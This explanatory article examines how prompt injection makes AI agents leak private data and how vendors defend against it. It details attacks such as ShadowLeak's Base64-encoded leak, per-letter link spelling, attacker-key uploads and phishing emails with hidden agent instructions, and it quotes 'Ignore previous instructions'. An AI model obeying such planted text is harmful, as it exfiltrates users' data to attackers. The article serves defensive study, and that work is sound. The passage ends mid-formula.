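# Securing AI agents whose job is to send information out

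## Why does blocking outgoing data also break the agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results until a task is complete. Many agents exist to send information out by answering email, requesting web pages or posting to outside services. They need private information to do this work and a channel to the outside world to deliver the result. An attacker who can influence what an agent sends through that channel can steal private data without any other access to the user's accounts. Security engineers call this theft exfiltration. Blocking all outgoing data prevents it but also stops the agent from doing its job.

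### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text, and a surrounding program acts on some of it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program gives the model one text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the program run a named tool with particular arguments. To complete one turn of the loop, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and feeds the whole conversation back to the model.

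Costa and colleagues give this example of a request, slightly shortened here: "summarise my recent emails on Project X and send the summary to my manager". On the first turn, the model requests an email search for "Project X". The program runs the search and appends the messages it finds to the model's input. On the second turn, the model writes a summary and requests the email-sending tool, with the manager's address and the summary as arguments. The program sends the message and appends a confirmation. On the third turn, the model tells the user that the job is done.

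The search reveals nothing to anyone outside, but the email's recipient can see the whole message. That makes the email an outgoing call, meaning a tool call whose effects or arguments someone outside can observe. Costa and colleagues also count searches of the public web as outgoing calls, since a visit can show up in a website's analytics.

The model can only output a tool call, which the program then runs or blocks. Ordinary code in the program can therefore check each call before sending any data.

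### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the emails in the search results comes from an attacker and contains the words "Ignore previous instructions" and an order to send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address. On the next turn, the model receives this order together with the user's request and the legitimate emails. If the model follows the order, it calls the email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient and the stolen email as the body, and the program sends it. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the search and email tools are both working as intended.

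In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in data that the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, and his *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which the attacker types a database command into something like a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database can never run the input as a command.

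In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such cure, and may never have one, because they don't process instructions and data separately. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers mark the parts of a conversation with roles such as "user" and "tool", but the program joins everything into a single string before the model processes it, so the marks are just more text. Persistent attackers have consistently got past such markers, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions.

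Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the observation into a theorem. Imagine an ideal detector that examines one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, the detector's lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

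where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of representation differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a TV of 0.9, even the best detector errs 5% of the time.

The vectors that a model first assigns to the user's words and an attacker's words are certain to overlap somewhat, because "send" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, a word's representation also reflects the text around it, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it, so the theorem is somewhat weaker than its title suggests. The theorem also concerns only guarantees, so a model could resist nearly every attack in practice without contradicting it. It does not cover a separate program that decides which tool calls may run.

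### Three conditions for theft

Even if an agent follows a planted instruction, an attacker can steal data only under three conditions, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

The Project X agent meets all three with only two tools. Its mailbox holds private data and is also a source of untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can put text there. The sending tool lets data leave. The user would struggle to give up any of these, because the agent needs the mailbox to write its summary and the sending tool to deliver it to the manager. The agent could ignore all mail from outside the company, but then it would miss a supplier's email saying that the parts for Project X will be late.

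Blocking outgoing data would also break an agent that browses the web, though this is less obvious because browsing looks like reading. To load a page, the browser has to send the site's owner a request, which includes anything the agent has written into the page's address. Willison's examples of ways data can leave also include image loads and links that the user clicks. The pages are untrusted content, and the private data may come from the user's conversation or from accounts where the user is logged in. Without access to either source, the agent would have no private data to steal, but it also could not check an order or fit a flight around the user's calendar.

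Vendors usually respond to a demonstrated data theft by closing the route the data took. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, and notes that the vendors mostly responded this way.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has applied the same remedy to many routes at once with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and described its intended users as a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI began to extend it to personal accounts on 4 June.

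Lockdown Mode removes some of the ways ChatGPT can make network requests. ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It cannot display images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web. Deep research and agent mode are unavailable. Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot reach the network, and ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, explains that memory, file uploads, image generation and conversation sharing stay on. Network access in Codex, the company's coding assistant, also stays on.

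Willison (2026) welcomed the design because its restrictions are deterministic. They do not rely on an AI model to judge whether a request is safe, and a cleverly worded email could fool such a model. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against someone determined to steal data.

OpenAI says planted text can still reach ChatGPT in a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. It also does not guarantee that data cannot leave, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. The security company Check Point found one such gap, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

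How these rules affect the Project X request depends on the account. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and "write" actions by apps where these conflict with its protections. Sending an email is a write action with an effect outside the account, so the agent will probably fail at that step, if not earlier. The user can still safely upload the emails, get a summary and send it by hand, but the agent then only does the summarising.

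In a workspace that a company manages, the administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against write actions, even in trusted apps, unless the administrator can confirm that a malicious actor will not see the effect. The administrator cannot confirm this for an email tool that accepts any recipient. Leaving the tool off stops the agent from doing its task, but turning it on gives data a way out again. When the setting became available for personal accounts, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison that it "is not meant for everyone" and trades away some functionality.

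A more selective rule might stop the attacker's message and let the manager's through. This looks easy for Project X, since the program could allow mail only to the manager. It gets harder when the right action depends on what an email contains. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the approval only if it is real, but the email has the same wording if the sender made it up.

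Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof concerns an agent that cannot tell an honest request from an attack. Any policy must give the agent the same probability of acting in both cases, so lowering that probability to block more attacks raises the chance of blocking an honest request by the same amount. The proof does not establish that such indistinguishable pairs always exist. A cryptographic signature, a lookup in the company's records or a question to the user can show whether a claimed approval is real, which removes the trade-off for that claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. That seems right for an agent with broad duties and nobody to ask, but it is much less convincing for an agent that only ever writes to one manager.

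### What the attacker controls and sees

From here on, the attacker is the one in Costa and colleagues' threat model, who can tamper with any data that the tools fetch from untrusted sources, for instance by emailing the user or publishing a web page. The attacker may know the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and even the user's request, but cannot change them. The attacker cannot see what passes between the program and the model, but can see the outside effects of some tool calls, such as an email sent to the attacker's address or a request sent to the attacker's server.

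There is less agreement about how far to trust the model. Costa and colleagues treat it as a trusted part of the system, though they expect planted text to mislead it and expect it to make mistakes on its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the stricter assumption that the model is untrusted and that security must depend on the code around it. That code includes a reference monitor, an ordinary program outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs. If the model requests a forbidden action and the monitor refuses it, no violation has occurred. The stricter assumption is better for judging defences, because a defence that works whatever the model requests will still work when the vendor replaces the model.

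### Utility and attack success rate

Researchers evaluate defences against this attacker on utility and attack success rate. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Researchers often measure both on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts that pairs users' tasks with attackers' tasks. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, uses a version with 949 such pairs.

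The two rates do not have to add up to 100%. An agent can send the summary to the manager and the stolen email to the attacker in the same run, and *SecOPD* allows that run to count as a success for both. *AgentDojo*'s original definition of utility under attack is stricter because it requires the agent to complete the user's task without any adversarial side effects, so utility figures from different papers are not always comparable.

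Attack success rate and utility can each mislead when reported alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, contains a less extreme case. With no defence, a fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard, a filter against prompt injection, reduced that to 0%, but it also cut utility without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of almost two fifths of the work the agent had been finishing. Even with PIGuard in place, the attacks that *AutoDojo* generated succeeded 8.2% of the time.

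An attack's success rate depends just as heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Emails not tuned to the assistant made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. The rate rose to 96.7% when a second model revised the emails after each failure, with three separate attempts of up to 15 rounds in each of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

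## How does data leave through channels the agent is allowed to use?

An attacker can steal data by making an agent send an email, but the agent's requests for web pages or images can carry data just as well, and the user may never notice them.

### Web addresses, images and link previews

Web servers commonly log the full address of each page an agent requests. The part after the site's name can hold almost any text, such as a search term. An attacker who runs a site can therefore plant an instruction for the agent to add a private detail to an address on that site and load that address. The detail then appears in the attacker's log, even if the page does not exist.

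An agent restricted to reading can still send data out. Anthropic's page-fetching tool for its Claude models can make only GET requests, the kind a browser makes to retrieve a page, and not POST requests, the usual way to upload data. But the address in a GET request also carries information outward, as dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie*.

An image in a chat reply can leak data without any tool call. The model writes the image's address into its reply, and the user's browser requests the image from that address as soon as the reply appears. If planted text has made the model put private data into the address, the image's server receives the data. A reference monitor that checks only tool calls would miss this, because the request comes from the user's browser. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. His blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based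 Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on Embrace The Red, mentions dozens of similar vulnerabilities in AI products since then.

An email that looks harmless can also leak data through its images. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes a May 2026 case involving Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent that could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Those emails could include images hosted on an attacker's server, which the user's mail program contacted when the user opened the email. An attacker could use this to obtain links for downloading the user's OneDrive files without a login.

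Link previews can leak data without the user clicking anything. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a linked page when a message arrives, to show its title and a thumbnail. If an agent talks to its user through such an app and planted text makes it include a link with private data in the address, the app immediately sends that data to the attacker. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* demonstrates this with OpenClaw, a popular agent that was exposed in its default Telegram configuration. One setting turns the previews off. Willison (2024) had described the same risk for chatbots in Slack, where apps can also disable previews for the messages they post. Users lose very little without previews because the link still works, but clicking it still sends the data to the attacker.

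### Recipients, message text and accounts

An attacker can steal data more directly through email by changing the recipient, as in the Project X example. A program can catch this fairly easily if the user named the recipient in the request. But if the user wrote "reply to everyone who asked about the delay", the agent has to take the addresses from the emails themselves, and the attacker can supply one.

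An attacker can also add data to a message without changing its recipient. Suppose a supplier emails to ask when Project X needs its parts, and the user tells the agent to reply. If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to include the project's budget, the agent might send both the date and the budget. The call will pass a check on the recipient because the user wanted to reply to this supplier, even though the user never agreed to share the budget.

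The last route sends data through a service the agent is allowed to use, but into the attacker's account there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by default allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of approved domains. One of these was Anthropic's own API, where customers can store files. According to Willison, PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that planted text could make the agent upload the user's files there with the attacker's API key, which identifies the attacker's account. The attacker could then download the files from that account.

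Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger had already used the same file service to take data from Claude in 2025. In *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration*, Oasis Security later combined this technique with two other weaknesses, a way to hide instructions in a link to Claude and a redirect on claude.com. The combined attack worked in an ordinary Claude session, even though the user had connected nothing to it.

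### ShadowLeak

In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed how an ordinary inbox task could leak data through a web address. They attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web at the same time.

In the demonstration, the user asked Deep Research to research the day's emails about a process for new employees. The inbox contained a genuine email from the personnel department with an employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker, whose instructions could be hidden in tiny or white text. Deep Research read both emails, as the task required. It then opened a web address that pointed to the attacker's server and included the employee's details. The user did not have to open the attacker's email or click anything.

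Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes several failed attempts before the attack worked. The agent refused plain requests to send personal data out, and it sometimes searched the web for the attacker's address instead of opening it. The attack became reliable when the planted text also told the model to encode the data in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols that anyone can reverse. According to Radware, the model encoded the data before passing on the request, so a later security check received only a harmless-looking string. Radware could study OpenAI's system only from outside, but the final version of the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

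The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network and computers could not have seen it. OpenAI already had a check, called url_safe, on the addresses from which ChatGPT loaded images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research could open, so the attacker could use any server.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

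OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports a way round this rule. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses one after another. It never altered an address, but the attacker could read the data from which ones it opened.

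Radware reported this second flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only under limited conditions, including that the link appeared in a well-known public index, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

### The hole in Claude's page-fetching tool

Anthropic applied a similar rule to the page-fetching tool it released to developers for Claude in September 2025. Claude could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message, in search results or on a page it had fetched earlier. Willison (2025) thought this blocked the most common attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to build an address out of private data. Anthropic warned that some risk remained.

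Permission to follow links from fetched pages was enough for an attack in a demonstration that Ayush Paul published in July 2026. He used a website for an invented coffee shop, and Claude's legitimate job was to read the site. Claude also had access to private data, because the Claude app keeps memories of a user's earlier conversations.

Paul's site showed Claude a page where AI assistants supposedly had to enter the user's name to get in. The page had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each link led to another page with more links. Claude spelled out the name by following them, and the server recorded which links it followed. The site could generate the next set of links after every step, so Paul didn't have to prepare the addresses in advance. It also served these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for a person to spot.

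Willison (2026) recounts that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. Claude can still open addresses that the user types or that its search tool returns.

This fix makes some legitimate tasks harder. If a user asks Claude to read a software manual whose first page links to 20 chapters, Claude can no longer follow those links. It has to find each chapter with a search or ask the user for the address.

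### Hidden instructions in real phishing email

ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and Paul's website were demonstrations by researchers. By autumn 2026, security companies were also finding instructions for AI agents in emails sent by criminals.

On 7 October, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The email used a password-protected attachment to lure the human reader. It also contained hidden text that could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

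On 22 October, Sublime Security, another email security company, observed a campaign that emailed fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers. Trent (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* that the emails contained instructions, written in invisible characters, for any agent reading them to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to an accounts-payable address at the target's own company. The attacker apparently hoped that someone there, or another automated process, would pay.

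The aim was fraud, so no private data had to leave the company. But the method would work equally well for theft, because it relies on an agent forwarding mail at a stranger's request. When Sublime tested the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the email as an attack and recommended reporting it.

It is hard to tell from these reports how common attacks on email agents are. Both companies sell protection against them, and neither report establishes that an agent obeyed the instructions in a victim's mailbox. A few months earlier, in June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing tried instead to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless.

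Counting emails with invisible characters would also overestimate how many try to instruct an AI model. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that instead used the characters to break up words like "funding" so that ordinary filters would not recognise the words. Microsoft's detections of the characters rose sharply on 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

### Checking whether an address is already public

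OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a test that the company currently uses to defend against leaks through web requests. An address containing a user's secret is almost certainly new, so an address that was on the public web before the agent tried to open it, and got there independently of the user's conversation, is unlikely to contain that user's data.

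A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so it cannot pick up an address from them. Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or an image, a program checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. If it is, ChatGPT loads the page or image without asking.

If the address is missing, OpenAI treats it as unverified. The program either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation and lets them decide whether to open it. As Rehberger understands the system, an address the user types into the chat also counts as safe for that session.

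OpenAI considered using a list of trusted websites but rejected it as insufficient, partly because of redirects. Many reputable sites have links that forward the visitor to another site, so a request can pass a check on the first site and still end at the attacker's server. Tenable (2025), a security company, got images past OpenAI's earlier image check, url_safe, by using bing.com links that forwarded to other sites. Under the newer test, a redirect link that the agent had filled with private data would be a new address, so it would fail even if it was on a trusted site.

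The other reason was that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, because people visit far more sites than any list can hold. OpenAI worried that users would learn to click through the warnings without thinking. The public-address test lets ChatGPT open a known article on an obscure site that a list of famous sites would block.

The test will still interrupt some legitimate work. A colleague's link to a private document should never appear in a public index, and a search on a shop's website often creates an address that nobody has used before. In both cases the agent needs another source or the user's approval.

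It also leaves an attacker the method behind ZombieAgent, as long as the addresses are already public. Each address contains no private data, but the agent's choice among them does. If the attacker can see which of $N$ known addresses the agent opens, one choice can reveal up to

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits.}$$

Choosing one of 36 addresses can reveal about 5.2 bits, enough for one letter or digit. Choosing one of 4,096 can reveal 12 bits, which is more than two characters. An address the agent writes itself could carry a whole paragraph in one request, so the test slows the theft considerably. It does little to protect a secret that fits into a single bit, such as whether a company has decided to accept a takeover offer.

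Rehberger, who described the trick in 2023, says OpenAI's technical paper on the test acknowledges this weakness. He notes that anyone with a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, and that an attacker could build a vocabulary of thousands.

Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes after the agent loads it, or preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. If the agent then tried to spell "Anna", the attacker's server would receive only one request for "a" and one for "n". An attacker could get around this by using a separate set of addresses for each position in the word, as ZombieAgent did, but would need to get many more pages into the index. Ten characters, each any letter or digit, would require 360 addresses.

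The public-address test protects only the parts of a product that use it. Rehberger found that OpenAI's earlier image check was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS. ShadowLeak exploited a similar gap, since Deep Research could open pages that the image check might have blocked. OpenAI presents the public-address test as one of several defenses, because a page with a well-known address can still contain planted instructions.

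### Approved destinations

The public-address test has no equivalent for email because an email to a manager normally contains new, private information that no public index could include. An administrator can instead approve destinations, but a domain name often reveals little about who will receive the data.

Approving gmail.com as a destination lets the agent email anyone with a Gmail account, including an attacker. Approving only complete email addresses is much safer and would work for an agent that writes to one manager, but it would prevent a sales agent from answering a new customer. Approving only addresses inside the company would not have stopped Sublime's invoice campaign, because the hidden text named an address at the target's own domain. Copilot Cowork leaked data through emails to the user's own inbox, which most people would consider the safest destination.

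Shared web services raise the same problem, because an attacker can collect data on a domain the agent is allowed to contact. Willison describes an attack by researchers on Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, planted text made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form. This worked because Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data included in a web address. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw.

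The default list of approved domains in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive. The list for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for business customers, still contained a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received the data sent to it. Both companies could fix these problems by removing the domains from their lists, but a company whose staff work in Google Docs cannot simply remove docs.google.com.

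For services like these, the check has to identify the account or document that will receive the data. In the Claude Cowork attack, the upload went to the same domain a legitimate upload would use, and the API key determined who could read the files. A program that accepted only the user's own key would have blocked the upload. For a Google Form, the program would have to recognise the specific form, because the form's owner receives the data no matter who submits it.

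### Content scanning

Companies also scan outgoing data for sensitive material such as card numbers, passwords or customers' names. These scanners can catch careless leaks and simple attacks, but data is easy to disguise, as ShadowLeak's encoded string shows. A scanner that decodes Base64 before searching would still miss a name sent one letter at a time, unless it joined the requests together, and it could miss a confidential decision that the model had reworded.

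Scanning is more useful for web requests than for email. An agent rarely has a good reason to put an employee's home address into a request for a web page, so a scanner can block such requests without disrupting much legitimate work. But the agent may need to email that address to the payroll office. Blocking the email would stop the agent from doing its job, while allowing it would let an attacker ask the agent to email the same text to someone else. To tell the two emails apart, the scanner needs to know where the address came from and who is supposed to have it, which the message text doesn't show.

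## Can the model itself be trained to refuse?

A content scanner cannot determine whether an employee's home address should go to the payroll office or to a stranger, but the agent's model might, because its input includes the user's request and the email that contained the address. If training could make the model ignore planted instructions, nobody would have to remove a tool or approve a list of destinations, so this defence preserves the most utility. A well-trained model could also handle cases that a simple rule misses. In the supplier example, it would send the date and leave out the budget.

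Models have also become harder to fool. The company Gray Swan runs public competitions in attacking AI models and builds a benchmark from the submitted attacks. The Decoder reports that on this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against the newer Opus 5.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train models to give an instruction more or less weight depending on its source. In OpenAI's ranking, the developer's standing instructions come before the user's request, and text from a tool has no authority of its own. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to teach this ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They created conversations with an instruction planted in, for example, a web page that the model had to read, and trained the model to answer as it would have without the planted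 instruction. They also trained it to follow user instructions that were compatible with the developer's, so that it did not learn to ignore too much.

Training of this kind makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it, and the role markers it relies on are still just text. It is also unclear how to apply a ranking when a user writes "do what my manager asks in her latest email". The user has given an email some authority, and the model has to judge whether the manager really wrote it.

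In the available figures, models do worse against indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content and are the kind an email agent faces. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

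### Screening inputs and actions

Vendors add separate detectors to catch some of what the model misses. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes two. Prompt injection probes check the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A classifier checks the tool calls the model requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic combines the two in auto mode, now the default in its coding agent, Claude Code.

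An attack has to get past both detectors, but their mistakes may not be independent. If a planted request looks like routine office business, the resulting email probably does too. The second detector is in the same position as a reference monitor, but it judges each call statistically instead of applying a fixed rule.

Detectors can also interrupt legitimate work. If an agent reads 200 ordinary emails a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them interrupts the agent twice a day. The filter PIGuard cut utility far more than that in *AutoDojo*'s tests. Anthropic's injection results show how much its probes reduce successful attacks, but they include no figure for the probes' effect on utility.

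### Results for current models

Anthropic reports that attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. Most of the successes came when the agent controlled a computer through its screen. In the tool-use scenarios, which are probably the closest to an email agent's work, the rate was 0.0% even with 15 attempts. These runs did not use the probes, so the result is good evidence for relying on the model itself, at least against known attacks.

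Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures, and against a set of fixed attacks on browser agents. The brackets in this table give the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded.

| Task | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without detectors | Success with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
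| Coding | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Screen control | Shade | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Web browsing | Fixed attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The browser test used auto mode, with both detectors, while the other tests used only the probes. Its rate of zero across 110 scenarios is encouraging, but the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

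Much of the weakness in coding came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The product passes a request to Opus 4.8 when one of Anthropic's classifiers flags it as possibly helping with a cyberattack. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack in that test came through Opus 4.8, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

That does not show that Fable 5.1 alone would resist the stronger attacker. It answered only the requests that the cyber classifier let through, so the attacks it faced may have been milder. Gray Swan also trained the original Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the newer ones. For an operator, the overall rate matters more, because an attacker needs only one of the models behind a product to obey.

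In Anthropic's report on the Gray Swan benchmark, all the Claude models did better than their competitors, the best of which was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a 9.2% attack success rate at 15 attempts. An independent test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, instead puts Google's newer models first. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, took long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on its own discoveries, with goals including data theft and ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1. The leaderboard is marked "k=5", which in such tests usually means five attempts per case.

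The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are about four percentage points each, so the test does not clearly separate them. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger, and 91.4% of the attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5. Choosing a resistant model is therefore worthwhile even if an operator also uses other defences.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can still fail against new ones. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences, including specially trained models and filters, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to each defence and revise their attacks after failures, success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

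The study shows that a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of security. It does not show that every trained model will fail as badly as those tested, because the attackers had more freedom and more attempts than many criminals would. It also did not test a program that blocks certain tool calls regardless of the model's output.

In its system card, Anthropic cites the study and warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security. The tests with Shade are part of its response. Anthropic calls the test conditions deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually does not know the target's exact setup and risks detection with each attempt.

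That is a fair objection to reading 56.87% as a forecast, but anyone who can buy access to the same model can build a similar email agent, revise an attack against it in private and send the victim only the final version. The attacker can even practise on a different model, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's best emails often worked on another vendor's model too.

Changes in published rates also show how much the results depend on the attacks. Opus 5's rate with 15 attempts was published as 2.0%, then as 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 system card. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and had started to include answers from fallback models, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

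In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. By September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the newer Opus 5, also in coding tasks and without the probes. The tests differed, so Opus 5 is not necessarily the weaker model. But an operator would have been wrong to conclude from the February result that coding agents were safe.

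### Prompt injection as social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a criminal manipulates a person into giving away money or information. Its example is an email about a company restructuring. The email mixes ordinary requests to finalise job descriptions and check a budget with an instruction for the reader's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". It says the assistant has full authorisation to do so. The email appears to come from Radware's ShadowLeak research, though OpenAI reports a 50% success rate in testing, which is lower than Radware's figure.

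This email contains no obvious phrase, such as "ignore previous instructions", for a filter to detect. To catch it, the filter would have to identify the compliance system as fake, often without information about how the company operates. OpenAI says filters that sort inputs into safe and malicious usually miss such attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie.

OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the damage when an attack on the model succeeds, as companies already do with customer service staff. A company trains its staff to spot customers who lie to get a refund, but some employees will still believe them, so its payment system also limits how much any employee can refund. OpenAI suggests asking what controls a person in the agent's position should have and giving the agent the same ones.

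OpenAI takes this approach with ChatGPT. The company says most attacks it knows of fail because the model has been trained to refuse them. When an attack does fool the model, OpenAI relies on Safe Url, the system that includes the public-address test, to prevent information in the conversation from reaching a third party without the user's consent.

The comparison with staff is useful, but a leak is harder to limit than a refund. A company can cap a refund at $50, while a single email can contain the whole payroll, and the company cannot take it back. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, whereas a lie that fools one employee may not fool the next. Anthropic warns that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

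Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects training to remove the need for such limits soon. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

### How small rates add up

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each one fails with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

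$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

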